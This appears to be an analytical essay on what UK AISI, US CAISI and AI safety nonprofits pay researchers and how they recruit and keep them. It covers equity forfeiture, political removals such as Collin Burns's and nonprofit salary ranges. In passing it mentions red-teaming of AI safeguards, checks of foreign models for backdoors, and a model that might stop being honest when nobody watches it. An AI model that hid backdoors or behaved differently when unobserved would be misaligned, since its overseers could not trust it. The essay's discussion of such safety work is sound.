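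But Hogarth received the market price when he sold, and nobody could have counted on a 225-fold rise, so he gave up far more than he knew at the time. His case also points to a cost that the earlier inequality leaves out. If a public employer makes recruits sell their shares in the companies it tests, they lose any later growth, even on vested shares. It isn't clear whether AISI applies such a rule to its researchers.

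Other recruits were at the start of their careers, such as Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a tech job in San Francisco. By 25 he was leading its red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses in their safeguards. He had no unvested equity to forfeit, and he got a lot of responsibility very early. In cases like his, it is hard to separate the appeal of the mission from that of a good career move. An employer may not need to, as long as it can keep offering both.

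The New York Times also reported that many AISI workers had walked away from multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Packages of that size are plausible even without the exceptional deals that make headlines. A company offer of $370,000 a year with $1.6 million in shares vesting over four years is worth about $3.1 million over that time.

"Many" is harder to support. The newspaper gives no number, and it describes AISI's staff as coming from intelligence agencies and academia as well as tech companies. AISI mentions former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind in its adverts, also without giving a number. It has also said its staff would "typically work at frontier AI labs", which could mean they used to work at one, had an offer from one or might have got an offer. Some recruits join at Level 4, where AISI pays less than £100,000, and any offers that junior recruits turned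 down were probably smaller.

"Walked away" is equally vague. One researcher might have resigned from Anthropic and forfeited $2 million in shares, another might have declined a written offer, and a third might never have applied to a company but felt sure of being hired. All three could fit the report, though only the first two gave up something with a measurable value. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a few senior people left frontier AI companies for AISI, and that some of its younger staff probably had good prospects at one.

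### What AISI offers besides money

AISI's most distinctive feature is its access to government decision-makers. Within days of arriving, Irving was advising on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of AI safety promises. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter from AISI when he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A company researcher can publish the same warning, but ministers have an obvious reason to discount it. For someone who cares about this kind of influence, the advantage of the public job over the company job, apart from money (*V* − *C*), could be large.

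Access to unreleased models is a strong selling point to academics, but a weaker one to researchers at AI companies. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, when no other government body outside the United States could do so. But a researcher at Anthropic already has the model and knows how the company trained it, which AISI's staff do not. AISI's advantage over a company is that it can study models from several competing developers. Its model transparency team, for example, can compare those models' written reasoning.

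This access also depends on the companies' cooperation. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Even so, AISI can't guarantee access to candidates who join mainly to study unreleased models.

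Good colleagues make recruiting easier. Irving writes that he had never worked anywhere so uniformly full of people who took AI seriously and wanted to do good. He recommends AISI to people early in their careers because they can work on a public mission and do advanced technical research under experienced mentors. AISI becomes less attractive when those mentors leave. In November 2026 its careers page still had recommendations from Irving and from Yarin Gal, a professor and former research director, and listed both as former staff.

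AISI also promises researchers the freedom to pursue their ideas without pressure to build products, and chances to publish. Publishing mattered a lot to many of the scientists in the earlier studies, but AISI keeps much of its work private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Irving found that bureaucratic obstacles shrank over time because people in government gave AISI more leeway after seeing good results. A new public programme wouldn't have such results to show in its first year.

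AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Only some jobs need a security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level. If these rules had been stricter, AISI might have been unable to hire someone like Davies straight after university.

### Who left

By the end of September 2026, two of the best-known people who had joined AISI from frontier AI companies had given up their full-time jobs there. Irving left for family reasons and planned to start a nonprofit alignment research organisation in the San Francisco area, where he was moving back. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung was stepping back from her full-time posts because of personal circumstances. She took a part-time fellowship at Stanford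 University's Hoover Institution. Neither Irving nor Leung mentioned pay, and there is no evidence that it was the reason.

Irving and Leung both kept ties with AISI. Irving planned to stay on as an adviser and help find his successor, and Leung became vice-chair. A public employer that treats former staff well can keep some of their time and much of their goodwill, although an adviser can't run a research team.

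The institute has also changed directors twice in about a year. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted within DSIT, and Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ to replace him in September 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and startup founder, took over. These ordinary moves within and around government are weak evidence about whether researchers stay.

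None of these leaders left for a frontier AI company. Leaders' departures attract press coverage and official announcements, but if an engineer leaves AISI for Anthropic at three times the pay, the only public record may be an updated LinkedIn profile.

Irving's departure also shows how public employers can lose people who still believe in the work. He still thinks governments have a critical role, but he also came to value AISI as an independent research organisation, apart from its place in government. People who mainly want independence can find it at a nonprofit, possibly with better pay and in a city they prefer. Those who mainly want to influence government policy have fewer alternatives, so they may be easier for AISI to keep.

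Temporary contracts lead to turnover even when everyone is happy. The New York Times reports that some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which sounds as if they chose a short stay. But the two-year term was also a condition of being hired through the exceptions. Some of the people hired that way might have preferred a permanent job, while others might have refused one, because two years away from company pay is easier to accept than giving it up indefinitely.

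Suppose that all 100 technical staff were on two-year terms and left when these ended. AISI would have to replace 50 people a year just to stay the same size. If half of them stayed for a second term, the average stay would rise to three years and AISI would need about 33 replacements a year. The real number is probably lower, since some staff may have permanent posts, but extending contracts would clearly save a lot of recruiting. (AISI asks its director to plan on staying at least three years, though this isn't binding.)

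AISI doesn't appear to publish its turnover. The nearest official figure, from a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, is that 148 people had left DSIT since its records began. That figure covers the whole department, so it can't be used to calculate AISI's turnover rate. Growth doesn't show turnover either, because the technical team could have gone from 30 to 100 by hiring 70 people and losing nobody, or by hiring 130 and losing 60.

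AISI treats pay and retention as unsolved problems. In July 2026 it advertised a £44,620 job, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, to work on the technical allowance, retention and "non-standard reward approaches", which it called top priorities for its director and chief technology officer. The New York Times had called recruitment a challenge two months earlier. In October AISI's job board had eight openings, at least four of them invitations to express interest, including one for a research director.

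These signs of difficulty don't establish that pay is the cause. AISI may be short of research directors because few people can do the job, or because those who can don't want to move to London. Its managers are also supposed to leave a post empty rather than make a mediocre hire, which keeps standards up but produces vacancies at any salary.

AISI probably has much of the information needed to distinguish between these explanations. The Commission's list excludes anyone who "subsequently declined and did not start in post", so a department may well know who dropped out at that stage. Those records would not include people who stopped replying earlier, as many did in Mexico, or people who saw the salary and never applied. AISI would also need to record why people left and where they went, to tell an engineer whose two-year contract ran out from one who left for a company salary.

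## Hiring and departures at the US government's AI testing centre

CAISI competes for the same researchers as AISI and probably pays them about as much. But its recruits may also lose the job, or see it change, for political reasons after they have taken the pay cut. Between June 2025 and November 2026 the Trump administration renamed the centre twice, gave it a new purpose, removed one director within days and told it to stop publishing its model tests.

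### What the centre does

On President Biden's instructions, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. The institute's job was to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together in a consortium.

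Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and shifted its focus towards American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI helps industry write voluntary standards, makes voluntary testing agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks. It also checks foreign models for backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system or change its behaviour.

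Much of the technical work could have continued under either name. Measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack takes the same skills if the purpose is safety or competition with China. But a researcher who joined to keep a check on American companies might have felt that the job was no longer the one they had accepted.

The centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications.

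The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre doesn't appear to publish a staff count, but its budget would pay for 40 people if each cost $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, and nothing went on computing or contractors. The real number could be higher if other agencies lend it staff. An employer this small could fill every post even if most of the researchers it approached said no.

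### The terms of a technical job

In 2026 CAISI advertised for a Member of Technical Staff on its Frontier Assessment team. The person hired would test American and foreign models, run machine learning experiments, track AI progress and brief officials, and might also lead a team.

CAISI used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip some of the usual federal hiring steps. The agency doesn't have to rate and rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. Managers can consider anyone who meets the minimum requirements, though certain displaced federal employees still have priority. CAISI can also make several hires from the same notice. This should help it hire candidates who have a company offer that expires in two weeks. But a shortage is a condition for using the authority, so we can't infer from it how many people have turned CAISI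 down.

The job is open at two NIST pay bands, ZP-IV and ZP-V. Judging by the experience each requires, they correspond roughly to grades 13 to 15, the top three grades of the General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale. Pay on that scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, so the best-paid technical staff at CAISI probably earn about as much as those at AISI. At that salary, the researcher in the earlier example would earn around $575,000 a year less than the company offered.

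CAISI can extend the appointment to a maximum of four years without making the employee compete for the job again. A recruit can leave early or stay long enough to finish a serious project, which suits a tour of duty. Staying all four years would cost the researcher in that example $2.3 million, compared with $1.15 million for two.

The trial period is the most worrying term. CAISI may require new staff to serve a year on trial, after which their employment ends unless an official certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Managers may consider performance and conduct, but also the agency's needs and the wider government's goals, so a researcher could do excellent work and still lose the job because those goals had changed. An official can also end someone's employment by not signing the certification, without having to justify it.

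In February 2025, when the new administration was preparing to lay off federal employees on probation, most staff at the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, were still on probation. Fortune (2025) warned that the cuts could destroy it. The institute survived, but elsewhere in government the administration quickly pushed out most of the AI experts hired under Biden, according to a press report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025). Agencies were then looking for people with the same experience.

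New staff must also file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of joining and again every year. Conflict-of-interest law is a bigger burden than the form, because it generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments. An employee who owns a lot of Anthropic shares might have to sell them and miss any later growth, as Ian Hogarth did at AISI, or avoid working on Anthropic's models, which would rule out much of the job.

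Some of the smaller requirements are a poor fit for AI researchers. CAISI classifies the post as an information technology job, so applicants must show competence in areas such as customer service. It reads only the first two pages of a résumé. Applicants can't qualify through education, and even the lower band requires a year of specialised experience at a fairly senior level. Unpaid experience counts, so research done during a PhD may be enough. Still, these rules make it harder to hire new graduates, who are usually the cheapest people for a public employer to attract.

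### The appointment and removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

Published accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Fall. An earlier version of her article said he would leave CAISI. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated the onboarding account in July.

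The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign days after he started leading the centre. Hindustan Times republished the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post also reported the request. The Associated Press later wrote that Burns had been "hired and then fired within days".

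The two accounts may both be partly right. CAISI's job notice counts the 30 days for financial disclosure from onboarding, which suggests that people go through onboarding as they start the job, so Burns could have been leading the centre before he finished the paperwork. The difference matters more to the Commerce Department, for which a change of plan sounds better than a dismissal, than to a researcher considering a similar move, since Burns had left Anthropic in either case.

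The White House probably removed Burns because of his connection with Anthropic. The Post reported that it did so after realising he had worked there, and the Journal reported that some officials attributed the decision to the administration's feud with the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. The Commerce Department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that it had decided to go in a different direction, but did not give this explanation.

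If the Post is right, the episode also suggests poor coordination, since Burns's last employer was public knowledge. A candidate could satisfy everyone at Commerce and still be unacceptable to the White House, and would have no way of finding out before resigning from a company.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote in a post that Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the job. This may well be true, because he would have lost any unvested shares by leaving, and a director of CAISI could hardly keep a large stake in a company whose models it tests. But neither Burns nor Anthropic seems to have confirmed it publicly, and there seems to be no reliable figure for the shares' value.

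Even without that figure, Burns is better evidence than most of AISI's recruits that researchers will accept less money, because he came from a frontier AI company. We don't know whether he needed the money or had other reasons to leave Anthropic. He was also going to run the centre, and a director gets far more influence and public attention than a research engineer on the same pay scale. We therefore can't infer from his decision how many researchers would take one of the centre's ordinary technical jobs.

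### A second resignation and an end to publishing

Fall had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Before that he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. He didn't leave a frontier AI company for the job, so his case is little evidence of whether a public-interest mission can draw people away from industry pay.

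Fall resigned in July 2026, after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A Commerce official claimed in Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But in April the department had described him to the Daily Signal simply as the centre's next director.

Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of the centre. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent replacement within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November. The lack of a permanent director makes recruiting harder, because an acting director who also runs NIST has little time to mentor researchers and can't promise recruits that the next director will keep their projects.

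CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments between the two resignations. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that put security agencies in charge of a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told CAISI to stop publishing while the government implemented the order. White House officials had already made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI kept testing models internally.

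Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He praised the centre's published work on security flaws in Chinese models and asked the White House to let it publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). More than four months later, the centre still wasn't publishing.

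CAISI's recruits therefore lose one of the few benefits that a public employer can offer without raising pay. They will also have less to show a future employer, which weakens the argument that a few years in government help a researcher's career. People who care mainly about national security may not mind, since they would expect much of their work to stay secret.

### The case for being close to the White House

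In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, and a White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information.

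The Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement. Critics told the news agency that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders would find that hard to detect while the centre isn't publishing.

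Others argue that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. This argument is serious because access to people in power was also one of AISI's main attractions. CAISI had been losing influence where it was. The White House left it out of a national security memo on AI threats in June and out of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of security flaws, in July. Closer ties might at least get its results to the officials who make decisions.

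The centre's work has already forced a company to act. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models over fears about their hacking abilities, and Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to make more before it could release the models on 1 July. A researcher inside Anthropic can recommend a delay, but managers can overrule them. Some people might value taking part in such a decision more than a publication.

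OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more funding. A budget of $20 million could pay for twice as many staff or much more computing power, but it wouldn't lift the federal pay ceiling. The White House might be able to do more about the ceiling, since the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, sits on the Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up in October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. There is no sign yet that the force plans to change how the centre pays or hires people.

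The centre's closeness to the White House also ties it to one president. Researchers who support the current administration may find the job more attractive, while others may refuse it or worry that the next administration will see them as political appointees. Independence matters especially to researchers who leave a company so that they can judge its models impartially. If the White House can keep their findings secret, they may be able to work more independently at an outside evaluation firm, even though AI companies can limit the firm's access to their models.

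Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. No such law seems to have passed by early November 2026. Permanent status would make the centre harder to abolish and could reassure people considering a four-year appointment. But NIST's own permanence didn't protect Burns's job or CAISI's freedom to publish. To deal with those risks, Congress would also have to set rules for removing the director and publishing test results.

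### What political risk costs a recruit

Early dismissal costs the most for people who forfeit shares to join. The company researcher in the earlier example, who would forfeit $2.4 million in shares, would give up a total of $2.75 million for two years in government, or about $1.4 million per year. If the government ended the job after one year, the researcher would have given up almost $2.6 million for that year. A new company job might make up some of the loss, but the researcher wouldn't get the forfeited shares back.

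A moderate chance of dismissal adds less to the cost than this example suggests. If the researcher thought there was a one-in-four chance of losing the job after a year, the expected cost per year of public work would rise by only about 12%. Someone with no unvested shares would still give up about $575,000 per year of public work, and could look for a company job if dismissed. For them, dismissal mainly means a disrupted career and perhaps a few months without pay.

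A change in the work can matter more, because it affects people whether or not they own shares. Pay aside, a researcher might value the public job at $600,000 a year more than the company job, as long as they can publish. They would then accept a pay gap of $575,000. But if publishing is worth $100,000 a year to them and they think there is a 50% chance of losing it, the public job's expected advantage falls to $550,000 and they would turn it down. They could take the job and leave if the rules changed, but the company might not repeat its offer.

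The Burns case shows that a public employer can find someone willing to leave a frontier AI company and still lose them for reasons unrelated to pay or ability. The risk was greatest for the kind of person CAISI needed, because researchers from the companies know most about how these models work, and a dispute between the government and a company can suddenly make its former staff unwelcome. A rule against hiring from Anthropic would exclude many of the best candidates, and even without one, people there may now assume they shouldn't apply.

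It is unknown how many people this has deterred. The Associated Press mentions departures from the centre without saying how many staff left or where they went, and CAISI doesn't appear to publish how many candidates decline its job offers. A fall in applications after April 2026 wouldn't prove deterrence either, because Anthropic's approaching IPO gave its employees another reason to stay.

AISI could serve as a comparison because it recruits from the same companies but didn't go through the same upheaval. If the share of candidates accepting CAISI's offers fell by 20 percentage points after April and AISI's fell by 5, the extra 15 points would be a rough estimate of how much American politics had reduced CAISI's acceptance rate. Both institutions make so few offers that the estimate would be very uncertain, but it would be better than counting directors' resignations.

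## Nonprofit alignment organisations and what they pay

AISI can't pay an ordinary researcher more than about $195,000, and CAISI probably can't either. Nonprofits have no such ceiling. Some now advertise base salaries close to those at frontier AI companies, while others pay no more than the government does. Nonprofits recruit many of the same people as AISI and CAISI, so a government institute can lose researchers who would never work for a company.

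### Advertised and actual salaries

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do on their own and how dangerous they might be. In 2026 it advertised a research job at $250,000 to $450,000, with much more possible for exceptional and very experienced people. Another job-board copy, titled *Member of Technical Staff*, lists $286,000 to $503,000, and it isn't clear which is newer. Both ranges overlap heavily with the $295,000 to $500,000 that OpenAI offers alignment researchers. According to its careers page, METR also matches retirement savings up to 8% of salary, worth up to $24,000 a year on a $300,000 salary.

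METR used to pay less. An earlier, undated advert offered $158,000 to $276,000, although that may have been for a different kind of job. Tax returns, which most US charities must file each year, are better evidence because they show what leaders and the best-paid staff actually earned. METR's return for 2024, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists six technical staff. Five earned less than $250,000, the bottom of the newer range, even counting pay from related organisations. Some may have worked only part of the year, but METR has probably raised its pay a good deal since then.

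FAR.AI, which tests models and does alignment research, pays salaries much closer to the government's. An older advert offered research scientists $100,000 to $175,000, and FAR.AI later raised the range to $120,000 to $190,000. In tax data reproduced by Siviq, apparently for 2024, a research scientist and a research engineer each earned a base of about $135,000. But FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries, and $150,000 buys much more in most of them than in Berkeley.

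Resolution, which former AISI researchers helped to found in 2026, has the widest pay range. Its job advert, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists five pay levels, from $236,000 to $930,000. Strong researchers who can complete a well-defined project would typically join at $236,000 or $346,000, and someone leading a larger area at $451,000. The advert is for philosophers, but Resolution probably uses the same levels for its other researchers.

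Redwood Research, another technical nonprofit, does not include salaries in its job listings. Its tax returns, published in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, show that its chief scientist earned about $315,000 in 2024 and its chief executive about $272,000.

These figures can be compared with pay at three other employers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the older AI safety nonprofits, offered $120,000 to $230,000 in its job listing *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*. An AI safety researcher on the public university scale would earn $124,200 to $156,000, according to UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026). Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit with a much broader remit, typically pays its researchers $82,500 to $118,000.

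| Employer | Role | Date | Annual pay before benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Research scientist, philosophy | September 2026 | $236,000–$930,000, in five levels |
| METR | Research staff | 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| Redwood Research | Chief executive; chief scientist | 2024, actual pay | $272,000; $315,000 |
| MIRI | Technical governance manager | Undated | $120,000–$230,000 |
| AISI | Research staff | September 2026 | About $87,000–$195,000 |
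| FAR.AI | Research scientist | Undated, after mid-2025 | $120,000–$190,000 |
| UC Berkeley | AI safety researcher | February 2026 | $124,200–$156,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | Researcher to senior researcher | Undated | $82,500–$118,000 |

The lowest salary in METR's range is well above the highest in FAR.AI's, so a single figure for nonprofit pay makes little sense. The researcher in the earlier example, with a $770,000 company package, would give up about $320,000 a year at the top of METR's range and $580,000 at the top of FAR.AI's, which is about what they would give up at AISI.

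### Donors can fund salaries but not shares

A government has to justify a researcher's salary against what other public servants earn, whereas a nonprofit's board mainly needs to find the salary reasonable and persuade a donor to fund it. Funding can come quickly. Resolution reports that its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation.

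A charity can't offer researchers equity, because a share is a claim on a company's future profits and a charity has no owners to receive them. Resolution promises pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but admits that it won't match the equity AI companies offer.

Even a nonprofit that paid the same amount in cash would be offering something different. Suppose that a company grants a researcher $1.6 million in shares over four years, and a nonprofit adds $400,000 a year to its salary instead. If the share price never moves, the two offers are worth the same. If the price doubles in the first month and stays there, the company researcher receives $3.2 million and the nonprofit researcher still gets $1.6 million. The nonprofit researcher could use the cash to buy shares in a listed company, but nearly all of it would arrive after the price had gone up. (An organisation that evaluates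 AI companies may also not want its staff to own their shares.)

Cash is safer than shares. If the share price halved in the first month instead, the company researcher would get only $800,000. Someone who thinks AI shares are overpriced, or who needs to be sure of making mortgage payments, might reasonably prefer the nonprofit's offer. But people who choose AI safety research probably expect AI to become very powerful, and many may expect the shares to do well for that reason.

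Donations can also fall sharply after a good year. Redwood received about $9.4 million in contributions in 2023 and less than $10,000 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop was less serious than it looks, because Redwood still had $6.5 million in net assets at the end of 2024, and nonprofits often receive several years' money at once. An earlier grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was for $10.7 million over 18 months. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from the same funder, about 12 times what it spent in 2024.

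FAR.AI is no less dependent on donors. Contributions made up 95.7% of its $24.3 million revenue in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*. In 2025 about 94% of the grant money listed in Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* came through the National Philanthropic Trust, which manages charitable accounts for other people, so the original donors aren't visible. FAR.AI also has some customers, and its *Research Scientist* says it tests models for OpenAI before release and does evaluations for governments. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* explains that it charges for such work to avoid subsidising private companies. Replacing donations with larger fees would make it more dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

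A researcher who joins one of these nonprofits therefore runs the risk that a donor will withdraw. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and if it stopped giving, Resolution would have to find another donor or cut jobs. Civil servants at CAISI don't depend on donors, but they face a comparable political risk.

Much of the money for higher nonprofit salaries may come from the AI companies' own success. Stan reports that in September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned listings. Coefficient Giving hopes to direct some of that money, and only part of it would go to AI safety. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, had already moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025.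 Forbes India's *Change agents* puts its value at an estimated $500 million that November.

Nonprofit budgets and company equity will tend to rise and fall together. When AI shares go up, donors can fund better salaries, but the equity a recruit gives up is also worth more. A fall in AI shares would make company jobs less attractive just when nonprofits had less money to hire. Government salaries don't depend on share prices, so AISI would have an unusual advantage in a crash.

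### Resolution and AISI's alignment researchers

In June 2026 Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies how training shapes what neural networks learn, to launch a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, after learning that a friend's startup was already called Sequent, according to Irving.

Resolution wants better reasons than passing tests to trust a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people. For example, a model might behave honestly in ten thousand test conversations. Resolution would like a theory of training that explains whether the model will still be honest when it runs a project for months with nobody checking. The organisation plans to have AI systems do much of the mathematics and many of the experiments, because its founders think superintelligence could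 arrive within a few years.

Resolution said in its launch post that it aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It initially sought to raise $100 million to $150 million, then at least ten times as much if the first projects go well. It plans for most staff to work in Berkeley and others to work remotely from places such as London and Melbourne.

The $160 million Coefficient Giving grant exceeds the initial goal, but $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Employing 60 staff at an average salary of $350,000, plus a quarter more for benefits and offices, would cost about $26 million a year. The other $108 million would cover that for around four years if Resolution spent nothing on computing, though it plans to spend heavily on that.

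Resolution was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, a blog post that carried a recruitment notice at Resolution's request. An operations job at Resolution, listed on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board at $198,000, pays slightly more than the top of AISI's research scale. According to the listing, Resolution is heading for more than 60 people in six months, but the board used AI to write that text.

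Resolution brought together thirty people in two months, but this doesn't prove that a well-funded mission can quickly draw researchers from industry. Many of the thirty already had public-interest jobs, since Resolution absorbed Timaeus and hired several people from AISI. The launch post names seven founders and credits only Irving with experience at a frontier AI company, though for most of the others it gives only the organisation they were leaving. Irving had moved from DeepMind to AISI two years earlier. Daniel Murfet, another founder, had given up the security of a tenured post in pure mathematics to join Timaeus, but his move isn't evidence about company pay.

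Five more theorists have since joined to form a team that studies the foundations of agency, in the tradition of earlier work at MIRI. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes the team's questions about concepts, trust and game theory. Gillen considers slowing the race to superintelligence a higher priority than technical safety work, and he doubts that the team's research will help much if superintelligence comes soon. A frontier company would be a poor fit for someone with those views, however much it paid. Resolution's salaries may help the team work full-time on its questions, but Resolution probably didn't have to outbid OpenAI to hire its members.

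### The founders' reasons and guesses about pay

The founders wanted a large new organisation because, they argue, no small theory group has yet changed how companies train their most capable models, and automating research takes more engineering than such groups can afford. They also expect researchers with different approaches to make faster progress in the same building. A large organisation can raise money more easily and share the cost of good security, which companies may require before they let it use unreleased models.

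They chose not to join a company partly because "we might need to yell" if alignment turns out to be very hard. They also think that company safety teams have concentrated on too few approaches, and that it would be hard to avoid being drawn into more urgent work there. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed their independence in *Import AI 461*.

Pay isn't among these reasons. The founders' launch post compares their plan with small nonprofits and AI companies but not with government, so it doesn't explain why they couldn't have built the same thing inside AISI. Irving has separately given family reasons for moving back to California.

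We don't know whether Resolution's founders left for better salaries. Neither Irving's pay at AISI nor the founders' salaries at Resolution appear to be public, so we can't tell whether he got a raise. The founders also launched before announcing any funding, which makes it less likely that they were seeking financial security.

A more plausible guess is that AISI's pay rules mattered to the founders because they limited what the founders could offer recruits. They wanted to hire well-known theorists and engineers in large numbers. AISI could offer a research lead £145,000, while Resolution can offer $451,000 for a similar role. A director who doesn't care about their own pay may still leave government so that they can pay others properly. This too is an inference, but it would explain the choice without assuming that anyone's commitment had weakened.

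The move shows a problem with relying on mission to make up for low pay. A mission can set a public employer apart from a company, but not necessarily from another public-interest employer. A researcher at the top of AISI's pay scale who accepted a $346,000 offer from Resolution would earn about $150,000 more a year, though some of the raise would go on living costs in Berkeley. If they considered the work at AISI and Resolution equally worthwhile, their sense of purpose would give them no reason to refuse the offer.

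The percentage difference could be larger for junior staff. Someone on £90,000 at AISI would nearly double their salary at Resolution's lowest level, if Resolution considered them experienced enough. AISI still has things that a nonprofit can't easily copy, particularly its influence on ministers, and a researcher who joined for that may not find Resolution tempting. Researchers who came to AISI for interesting safety research under good mentors are the most likely to leave.

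The launch post names only three people from AISI's technical staff of over 100, with more to follow. But one was its chief scientist, and the alignment team had run the £30 million Alignment Project, which funds outside research. Three experienced leaders may be harder to replace than fifteen junior engineers.

### The shortage of experienced researchers

Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit early-career people who need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and have asked for ideas for how the field could support them, such as posts similar to postdoctoral fellowships. The policy may not cover every team, because Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later.

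The founders also admit that they may worsen a shortage. They say that one of the main obstacles to spending the available money is a lack of experienced researchers who could help found new organisations, and Resolution is trying to hire those same people. Junior researchers could lose out twice, since Resolution isn't hiring them and may be taking the people who would have trained them elsewhere. If a senior researcher who supervises four junior ones at AISI moved to Resolution, AISI would have four people without a supervisor and might have to stop hiring junior researchers.

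Other nonprofits seem to have trouble finding the same kind of person. METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* listed a salary of up to $450,000 and a $21,000 reward for anyone who referred a successful candidate. In its 2026 research advert, METR also looked for people who could manage a team, judge researchers' work across several problems and notice early when something was going wrong. FAR.AI wants senior researchers in several fields and offers to build a project around an experienced scientist with a strong idea.

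Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint on hiring in 2024, at least at two of these organisations. METR's revenue exceeded its spending by $5.4 million that year, and FAR.AI's did by $15.7 million. Donors may have given part of each surplus for later years, so neither organisation was necessarily free to spend it all on new staff. Still, an employer with a large surplus and a $21,000 referral bonus is probably short of suitable candidates. It is much harder to tell whether those candidates don't exist or keep choosing companies, because none of these nonprofits appears to publish how many people decline its offers.

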